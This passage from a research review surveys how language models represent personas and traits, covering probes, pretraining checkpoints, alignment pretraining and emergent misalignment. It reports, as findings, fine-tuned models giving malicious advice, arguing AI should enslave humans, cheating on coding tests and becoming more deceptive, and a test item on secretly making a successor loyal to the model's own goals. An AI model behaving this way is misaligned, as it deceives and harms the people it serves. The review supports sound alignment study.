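| 8 reasoning personas | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.83 |
| 8 reasoning personas | Phi-4-reasoning | 2.68 |
| 8 reasoning personas | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 1.85 |
| 75 social roles | Qwen3-8B | 3.39 |
| 75 social roles | Qwen3-32B | 4.42 |
| 75 social roles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.03 |
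| 75 social roles | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.56 |

The figures for social roles come from Qin and colleagues, who found a higher effective rank in the larger model of each family.

All these numbers are small, but a low effective rank is easier to obtain than it looks. Suppose k directions have equal length and every pair has the same cosine c. Their effective rank is then:

k / (1 + (k − 1)c²)

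Eight directions with a cosine of 0.5 between each pair have an effective rank of 2.9. For forty such directions it is 3.7, and it can never exceed 4, even though each added direction contributes a dimension that the others lack. Moderate overlap among all the directions is enough to keep the effective rank this low. Herrmann and colleagues' personas could overlap just because each one contrasts an instruction to work in a certain way with an instruction not to. An effective rank of three is therefore compatible with eight separately adjustable personas, and it is only weak evidence for compactness in the sense of few shared dimensions.

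It is also unclear whether these eight directions capture personas. Herrmann and colleagues tracked a model's position along each direction as it reasoned and used those positions to predict whether its final answer would be correct, but random directions predicted this about as well. They also had another model label each paragraph with the persona it expressed. Ranking personas by internal activity matched these labels better than ranking them by overall frequency in only two of the four models. Steering with the directions improved accuracy in three models but lowered Phi-4-reasoning's from 53.0% to 38.5%.

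Effective rank can also change after pretraining. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave Qwen3-235B descriptions of 1,000 personas and recorded its activity at the last token of each prompt. They then trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. At the final layer, the effective rank in the insecure copy was 10.5% below the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure copy. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two copies differed by only half a percentage point. They ran each kind of training only once, so the effect could be partly due to chance.

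### Averages and judges

Averaging over 1,200 answers keeps what a role's answers have in common and removes most of what depends on the question. A character who is frank about money and evasive about love would therefore have an average halfway between honest and dishonest, close to that of a character who is slightly evasive about everything.

Averaging over questions can discard a lot of information. Suppose a role has a general effect on a model's activity plus effects specific to each question, and that the specific effects vary as much as the general one but are unrelated from one question to the next. Averaging over 240 questions would leave 1/240 of the question-specific variance. The resulting map could look simple even if the network represented each character in a complicated, topic-by-topic way. This matters for the broad-lever sense, because an accident that made a model dishonest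 only about money would be hard to see on such a map.

Models also served as judges. GPT-4.1-mini decided which answers counted as playing a role, and Lu and colleagues dropped any category of performance with fewer than ten answers for a given role. If the judge relied on obvious signs, such as archaic words from a bard, it would have favoured exaggerated performances and pushed the roles further apart. For harmful answers, the researchers used a different judge, DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 examples. It is probably easier to judge whether an answer explains how to commit a crime than whether it fully inhabits a character.

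Another risk is that the map may partly reflect one language model's idea of how characters differ, because Claude Sonnet 4 helped with the roles, traits and questions. Lu and colleagues suspect that their data misses some dimensions of persona, and they note that none of their three models was at the frontier or running as a reasoning model.

### Emotions through a story

Averaging also removes changes over time, which a reader of fiction has to follow. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tracked these changes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using short machine-written stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole. The sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures further down, and both ratings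 reverse when he rescues them.

The researchers also recorded the model's activity while it processed the stories with no question attached. Linear probes on this activity predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model therefore represents the emotions in a readable form even without a prompt to do so.

The emotions also appear to share dimensions. When the researchers compressed the ratings into two dimensions, the distances between the six emotions correlated at 0.93 with distances in a human study that placed emotion words by pleasantness and intensity. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its anger ratings and lowered its happiness ratings, and emotions closer together in the compressed space tended to move together more. If honesty and deference overlapped in a similar way, steering a model to be less deferential could also change how honest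 it was.

The evidence for the compressed space is weaker than the correlation of 0.92 suggests, because six emotions give only fifteen distances. The researchers chose the emotions by hand, and six ratings can span at most six dimensions. Ratings and activity also matched fairly well for a comparison set of six arbitrary concepts, with a correlation of 0.71. The ratings describe the story as a whole, and a sad story can have a cheerful hero and a detached author, so they are neither character variables nor author variables.

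### Directions that change meaning within a conversation

A probe is useful to an auditor only if its direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this meaning can change. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with answers and fitted a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe worked well on new questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few exchanges with reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too, and false answers now scored as factual. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

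The first probe might have tracked the answer the model ought to give, which is usually the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new factuality probe on data that included correctly labeled opposite-day examples. They tested it on conversations that another model or a person had scripted, including one in which the Assistant praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about chakras reversed, and the model's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero.

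The readings depended on whose words the model was processing. In a script where two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. They changed much less after science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the readings changed little in the 4-billion-parameter version.

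Lampinen and colleagues think this fits the role-play account. On that account, the direction is a character variable for belief, tracking what the current speaker would treat as true. The network may still represent the actual facts elsewhere, since a probe's failure along one direction doesn't rule out another direction that encodes them. The researchers tested only a few conversations and measured activity after the answer had appeared, so they could not check whether these representations cause the model's answers. In separate steering experiments, though, the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

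Preferences may depend on the character too. *Where is the Mind?* describes work by Gilg and colleagues (2026) on a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. When the model plays the ordinary Assistant, the direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. An auditor could use it to learn which tasks the current character prefers, but would need other evidence to identify the character.

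The Assistant Axis may also represent different speakers in different turns. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. They held the model's activity near the Assistant end of the axis, but only while the model was writing. During the user's turns, the readings along the axis were almost the same as without this intervention. They suggest that the axis represents the user during those turns, although they tested only one model on one conversation.

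In a second small experiment, they kept the text of the conversation unchanged but shifted the model's stored activity from the Assistant's earlier turns by about 15% along the axis at 16 layers. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, while the edited model called itself a language model in all ten. The character in the model's answers evidently depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text.

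## Evidence from pretraining checkpoints and altered pretraining data

Lu and colleagues steered base models along the Assistant Axis and showed that a pretrained network can use such a direction, but not when or why the direction formed. Researchers can get closer to the cause by looking for trait directions in checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, and by changing the training text to see whether the model's character changes. Some trait directions form early in pretraining, and text about AI systems in the training data affects how the model behaves as one. Neither result yet shows that the model forms these directions by inferring the traits of authors.

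### Four traits in seventeen checkpoints

In the main checkpoint study, Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for directions for four traits in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor. They used 17 checkpoints, most of them early, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens.

Each prompt described Alex as either wanting to cause harm or having a strong ethical compass. The model then completed a sentence about him, such as one about what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. The researchers combined 20 such situations with five pairs of descriptions for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored the completions from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those above 50 on both. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of description, then added this direction to the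 same checkpoint's activations while it completed new sentences that came with no description of Alex.

The method first worked at about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Random directions of the same size and directions computed after shuffling the labels on the completions had almost no effect. The real directions had 3 to 10 times as much effect as these controls. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could, while the model with the evil direction added wrote that he would kill them.

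The traits appeared at different points in pretraining. The evil direction had roughly its full effect as soon as the method worked, while the humorous direction still had little effect at the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is in web text.

### Why the onset is an upper bound

Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that the directions existed by 13 billion tokens, but they may have formed earlier. The method needs a model that can write coherent text in which a judge recognises the trait, and a network might distinguish cruel text from kind text before it can write either. The reported onset is therefore an upper bound on when the directions formed, although the paper calls it a lower bound. A probe on human-written text would avoid this problem, because the model would only have to read.

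The percentage also makes the onset sound earlier than it is. Thirteen billion tokens is roughly ten billion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 200 years. If the developers had trained the model for twice as long, the same onset would have come at 0.11%.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Persona directions already worked at its first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. This supports an early onset, but the checkpoint is too late to test the figure of 13 billion tokens. The humorous direction worked better in Apertus than in Olmo, so its weakness in Olmo may be specific to that model.

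### Word association or author inference?

A direction that only made words like "kill" and "steal" more likely would also make Alex's stories violent, and the judge would score them as evil. A variable for what a person is like should also change predictions of acts whose descriptions share no vocabulary with the evidence about that person.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured when a 1-billion-parameter model from the earlier OLMo-2 family learned two kinds of moral distinction. Some sentence pairs differed by one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Linear probes began to separate these after about 2 billion tokens. Other pairs used milder words whose moral meaning depended on the rest of the sentence, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, and these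 took about 10 billion tokens. Because a classifier that only counted words still got 63% of the milder pairs right, Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on three types of sentence and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the key words. The probes generalized to the fourth type.

A model can recognise loaded words well before it can combine milder ones. Both abilities might be present by 13 billion tokens, although the two models differ in size and training, so their token counts aren't strictly comparable. The early onset therefore doesn't favour author inference over word association. If anything, it slightly favours association, because evil, which has a conspicuous vocabulary, appeared early and humour, which depends more on context, appeared late.

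The published examples of steering towards sycophancy at 21 billion tokens support the same conclusion. In one, Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't. The steered model wrote that Alex was told the process was an improvement, and that his clients were happy and loved him. The text is full of approval and scored 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, even though Alex flatters nobody. At that stage the direction may have represented approval in general.

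The four traits do not include honesty. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy networks needed to know facts before they could recognise falsehoods, and if language models do too, honesty should take longer to learn. A better test of the early directions would be whether they change a model's choice between continuations with equally mild words, such as "protect" and "humiliate".

### From Alex to the Assistant

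The earliest usable directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the directions for the same traits at the end of pretraining. Unrelated directions in a space this large would usually have a cosine near zero, so the early and final directions are related, but only 9% of an early direction's squared length lies along the final one. The directions changed most at the start and changed little after that. The model's evil completions also became more sadistic as pretraining went on.

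Even so, the early directions raised the same traits in the finished Olmo assistant, and later ones generally worked better. The directions came from a fictional man, Alex, so the trait variables for Alex and the Assistant must overlap, though they need not be identical. The researchers added the evil direction at 55% of the typical length of the assistant's activity. If an early direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the final one, this still moves the activity along the final direction by about 17% of that length.

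The result was weaker in Apertus. Directions for evil, the most dangerous of the four traits, had almost no effect on the finished assistant when they came from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens, although early directions for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. Early directions for evil therefore clearly worked after post-training in only one of the two models.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil direction from dialogues and from short stories. Each version raised evil scores in all three formats, by 10 to 13 points on average, though the effect of the dialogue version on stories could have been due to chance. But the cosine between any two versions was below 0.5. If each version consists of a shared part and a format-specific part, and the shared part is equally large in all three, then it accounts for less than half of each version's squared length. The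 base model may have a single variable for evil, but none of the three versions isolates it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also applied the Olmo directions after each stage of post-training. After the model was trained to imitate example answers, the impolite direction had less effect and the other three had more. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning changed little further. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed. That fits these four directions, but the study, like Lu and colleagues' tests on base models, can't detect what post-training added.

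*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about moral language. All five moral categories it tested were linearly separable in all seven base models, and post-training changed this structure but did not create it. However, the paper counted a category as separable if it scored above 0.55, which is only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

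### Adding documents about AI systems

Checkpoints show when a direction appears, but finding out which text produces a disposition requires changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage with higher-quality data. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters. The artificial documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

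In each test question, a model was addressed as an AI and had to choose between a good and a bad action. In one, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles about AI safety, and the artificial documents described similar situations. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. Tice and colleagues also tried adding artificial documents only at the very end, where they made up half of an extra billion tokens.

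| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Badly behaved AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

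The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions and mostly survived post-training. This is good causal evidence that descriptions of AI characters change what a model does when addressed as an AI. The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might only mean that the model moved closer to guessing. The 74% after late training is much harder to explain that way.

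The effect on character was fairly narrow. Documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected the Big Five, and post-training removed most of the personality differences. Training on fiction with virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, did not produce the same improvement, even though the rewritten fiction contained more tokens than the artificial documents used at that stage.

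If the model had one broad variable for the goodness of AI characters, the stories should have helped more. Tice and colleagues suggest that they didn't because much of their text is plot and scenery, or because a model of this size can't easily generalize from everyday kindness to refusing power. The successful documents also closely resembled the test. The researchers trained each model only once and didn't examine its internal activity, so the experiment supports the idea that pretraining is a source of dispositions but doesn't show that those dispositions are compact.

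### A character present from the start

Tice and colleagues found that documents added at the end changed the base model most, but part of this change disappeared in post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a stronger case for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, the same invented persona judged the preceding text by a written set of values. A special marker introduced the comments and, later, the Assistant's answers.

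One model saw the comments throughout pretraining, and another saw the same comments only during midtraining. Minder and colleagues tested them on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results for a life-saving drug. Only early exposure made the models choose the risky option less often. It also made them rank truthfulness and justice highest, where the other models put learning and creativity. Late exposure worked as well as early exposure, or better, for making models resist prompts designed to make them misbehave.

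In the dilemmas, the advantage of early exposure was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model was also trained on five times as much text, so we can't attribute the difference to size alone. The benefits also shrank when the post-training answers did not match the persona, so the Assistant does not automatically adopt a character from pretraining, even when the same marker introduces both.

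Later training can weaken such effects. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on midtraining as mixed, with weaker effects in some studies when a model is under active pressure. Comparisons between kinds of training text are also easy to confound. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared training on documents about compassion with question-and-answer training, but the first model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second on about 0.19 million.

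### More abuse, or more law reports

Changing how common a trait is in the training text can change how clearly a network represents it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. When 4chan made up 25% of the text, linear probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate than in the model trained on clean text alone, and probes reached high accuracy in more parts of the network.

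This improvement is small, but superposition does predict an improvement, since more common features should get cleaner directions. As the share of 4chan text rose, the base models became more toxic but also easier to steer away from toxicity. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text produced less toxic output once steered. Something similar might explain why post-training brought Tice and colleagues' third model below the ordinary one. But toxicity is a property of a text as well as a trait of its writer. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the model trained with 4chan text, so vocabulary accounts for some of the improvement.

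Evidence that ordinary text changes a model's personality is weaker. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued training Llama-3-8B on 11 combinations of sources, such as court opinions, classic books and programming forums, with about 69 million tokens from each source. They then gave the models a Big Five questionnaire. The largest change from the original model was a fall in extraversion from 3.33 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

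The original model may have had little measurable personality to change. Random answers on a five-point scale would average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the model's results were similar: its five averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. Wang and colleagues also found that two components covered 73% of the variance in personality between models. This is poor evidence of compactness, because with five scores and about a dozen models, two components would cover well over half the variance even if the scores were unrelated.

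### Training with information about authors

The most direct test of author inference would change what the training text reveals about its authors. Several studies have done part of this. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) introduced the task of predicting a person's next word using their earlier writing. *Large Human Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier model with a learned vector for authors, which improved perplexity by 10 points on newspaper and scientific text. As with Shao and colleagues' Reddit users, much of the improvement may come from the authors' favourite topics.

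Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 889 million tokens by 117,656 people, with each person's documents grouped together, in date order where possible. Before this training, giving the model more of a person's writing helped a linear classifier predict the person's age and occupation from the model's activity, but worsened predictions about single documents, such as a review's rating. After the training, the extra writing helped on all eight tasks. Ordinary pretraining had apparently taught the model to pick up some facts about a writer, but not to use them well when reading a particular text. But the original model had not seen the extra training text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping by author.

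Other researchers have added labels to the training data. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, compared training with group attributes such as age, with individual users, and with both, and found that no approach was best. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then removed it.

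In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models on text labelled with its web address, topic or quality, then tested whether a probe could tell which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article. At an intermediate layer, the probe was least accurate on the model trained without labels. This seems to conflict with Higuchi and colleagues, who found that labels made models worse at inferring the source of a text. But they found this effect in the first few tokens, while the journalist probe could use up to 100. The probe was also non-linear, and it identified the journalists perfectly at later layers. In any case, a web address identifies a publication, which is very different from identifying whether a writer is honest.

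No published pretraining run appears to have labelled or removed information about authors' characters and then looked for trait directions. Researchers could do this by training one model on ordinary documents and another on documents in which every second sentence comes from a different author writing on the same topic in a similar style. The two corpora would contain much the same words, but in the second, an author's honesty would do little to predict the next sentence. Trait directions should be weaker in the second model if they come from tracking authors, and almost unchanged if they come from associations between words within a sentence. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models cost about $35,000, so a university group could afford to run this experiment.

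## Evidence from fine-tuning and steering

Training models from scratch on altered text is expensive, so researchers more often steer or fine-tune a finished model. Fine-tuning means training it further on a small set of examples. If a network uses one variable for a trait wherever the trait matters, changing that variable should alter behaviour in situations the examples didn't cover. Several experiments have found such effects, some of them large, but in others training changed little beyond the behaviour it targeted.

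### Truthful answers to unrelated questions

Besides training small networks on artificial agents, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on TruthfulQA, a test by Lin and colleagues in which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. They trained one copy on true answers to 80% of the questions and another on false answers, then tested both on the remaining 164. The facts in one question don't help answer another. For example, knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality is no help in judging whether one cold day disproves climate change.

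| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA, automatic judge | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA, human judges | Truthful answers on a second test, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| Ordinary search questions | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Training on the same number of ordinary questions didn't make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement. Truthfulness also rose on categories absent from training, such as misconceptions. A fifth of the data worked as well as four-fifths, as expected if the examples selected something the model had already learned.

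But the model may have simply learned to contradict the questioner, not to be honest. Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model that learned to contradict would improve on every topic. The second test, 83 questions about other common misconceptions, gives some reason to worry about this. Training on true answers raised the score there by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 11. Training on false answers lowered it by 23 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

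Joshi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from Alpaca's activity on the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe was right at most about 70% of the time, and did better on economics than on stereotypes. They suggest there may be smaller clusters of truthful sources, in which case Alpaca might have several local variables for truthfulness instead of a general one.

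### From insecure code to a malicious Assistant

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and argued that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and showed that it doesn't require training on code. They trained GPT-4o on bad answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every version became broadly misaligned, while versions trained on good answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o without safety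 training responded to the same kind of training in much the same way, so losing a learned habit of refusing doesn't fully explain the effect.

"Broadly" refers to the range of topics on which the model misbehaves, and most of its answers can still be acceptable. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. On eight open-ended questions, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same field.

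Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify". The success of such a weak signal supports compactness in the few-bits sense. Some of these models mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

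The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of good health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. After longer training, however, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The coding habit and the broader character are therefore at least partly separate.

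### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Flawed programs don't mention enslaving people. Marks and colleagues explain the connection between the two with the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. In the strict form of this model, fine-tuning is a kind of conditioning, or updating probabilities on evidence. People who secretly sabotage a customer's program are more likely than others to be malicious, so training on examples of sabotage raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious.

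On this view, how strongly a flawed program suggests malice depends on the circumstances as well as the code. Suppose a malicious programmer puts a flaw in half of his programs, and a decent but fallible one in 5%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten. If the customer asked for a flaw, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would supply one, so the odds would not change.

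When researchers tested this prediction by training on the same insecure code with prompts that explicitly request it, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Developers can use the same method, called inoculation prompting, when they can't avoid training on bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare the effect of the prompts to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

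The code is the same in both cases, so the experiment rules out the idea that training on insecure code is harmful regardless of context. But the result also has an explanation that doesn't involve characters. A model that already writes insecure code on request has little to learn from examples of it, so training may change its weights less.

One result from Wang and colleagues favours the account based on characters. They trained some models on cartoonishly bad advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and others on advice that was wrong in subtle, technical ways. The cartoonish advice should be better evidence of a joker than of a villain. Models trained on it did give more satirical or absurd answers, and they were slightly less misaligned than models trained on the subtle advice.

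However, no model in Vetter and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments gave misaligned answers more than 35% of the time, which is less than strict conditioning predicts. If each example multiplied the odds of malice by ten, a few dozen would make malice almost certain, and models train on thousands. One possible reason for the gap is that the examples could also fit an Assistant that is careless, or one that sabotages code but otherwise behaves well. Characters that predict the training examples equally well keep their relative odds from pretraining, no matter how many examples there are. A model could then answer as a villain in some conversations and as a careless programmer in others.

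### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few features at a time. They trained one with 2.1 million features on the model's activity over part of its pretraining text. They then picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased after training on bad answers, steered GPT-4o along each one, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

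The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The same direction thus responds to villains' lines in human writing and controls whether the Assistant behaves like a villain, which is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning changed the models' values through a character variable learned in pretraining. But an autoencoder trained on pretraining text could miss a direction that fine-tuning had created.

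Emergent misalignment involves more than this one direction. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature produced factual errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad answer also misbehaved in different ways, and none had the same mixture of faults that steering along a single feature produced. The ten directions overlap more than random ones do, but they are not interchangeable.

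Steering is a crude intervention, and if researchers try enough directions, some might cause misalignment by accident. To control for this, Vetter and colleagues compared selected features with random ones from the same pool, all of which fine-tuning had made more active. Across their four models, they selected 126 features whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), manipulation or mockery. Of these, 25 caused misalignment without making the answers incoherent, while the random features almost never did. The feature with the strongest effect, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to prompts that ask for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering along it made 62% of the answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had.

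How much fine-tuning increased a feature's activity did not predict how well the feature steered the model. In Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the feature that was best at causing misalignment was poor at reducing it. Some of the features that reduced misalignment most were associated with good behaviour. In Gemma 2, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty lowered the misalignment caused by bad medical advice from 27.5% to 1.25%. Several directions can therefore move a model between good and bad behaviour.

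### Villains on web pages

If these features come from human writing about villains, training on more of it might make the Assistant villainous. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. The top documents included fan pages about dark characters, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic political posts. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases.

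However, the models did not become coherently misaligned. The researchers tidied the documents and paired each one with a plausible user request, but the share of misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and many of the other answers became incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Under the same settings, training on pairs inspired by random documents made 4.0% of answers misaligned, so the villainous content mattered, but some of the effect came from the format or machine-written phrasing.

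This fits the persona selection account, in which a fan page about a villain is evidence about the villain, and the Assistant changes only when the examples show the Assistant itself speaking like a villain. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. But training on web pages also damaged the models' ability to answer questions, which may have hidden a change of character. Training on human-written answers in the normal question-and-answer format would help separate these explanations.

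### Persona vectors and early warnings

Wang and colleagues searched millions of features for ones that mattered. Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used a method that automatically turns a trait's name and plain-language description into a difference-of-means direction, called a persona vector (described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Steering against this vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

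Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Marks and colleagues report that training data, written instructions and examples in a prompt can all raise or lower a model's activity along these vectors. This supports the comparison with conditioning, since training and prompting seem to act on the same variable. The vectors also break down into narrower features, which for evil include psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A model could therefore in principle become more manipulative without becoming more insulting, and measuring its activity along the evil vector alone would not show which had changed.

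Such a vector would be most useful to developers if its activity changed during training before the model's behaviour did. Wang and colleagues saw this with the toxic persona feature when they mixed good and bad training examples. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, but the model's score on their misalignment test stayed at zero until bad answers made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The feature also became more active in a model they had trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored zero on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

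### Examples and steering on one scale

Putting examples in a prompt and steering a model look like very different ways to change its behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues propose that both change the network's probability that a persona is the right one to continue. Examples add evidence, as false claims did in the calculation about careless authors, and steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence. Both effects add up in log-odds:

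log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant a is the effect of each unit of steering, while γ and α determine how quickly evidence accumulates with more examples.

Suppose that b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is then:

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering strength 1 | Steering strength 2 |
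|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Steering at strength 2 adds about 12 percentage points with no examples and 76 points with 16, although it shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases. An intervention can therefore seem to have little effect and then suddenly change the model's behavior. Bigelow and colleagues used the formula to predict how many examples would bring a persona to even odds at each steering strength. Their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the observed numbers, close to the 0.98 correlation for the answer probabilities.

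This fit is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add, at least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is weaker evidence that the network is weighing hypotheses about a character, because the formula is an ordinary logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples. Because the terms add, a changed prior would also give the same fit as a fixed amount of extra evidence. An ideal reader would count each independent example equally, so α would be zero.

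The formula also fitted a task unrelated to personas, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The formula fails when steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues think that Phi-4-mini may represent the persona non-linearly, or that their method may have failed to find the direction.

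### Alignment training that stays narrow

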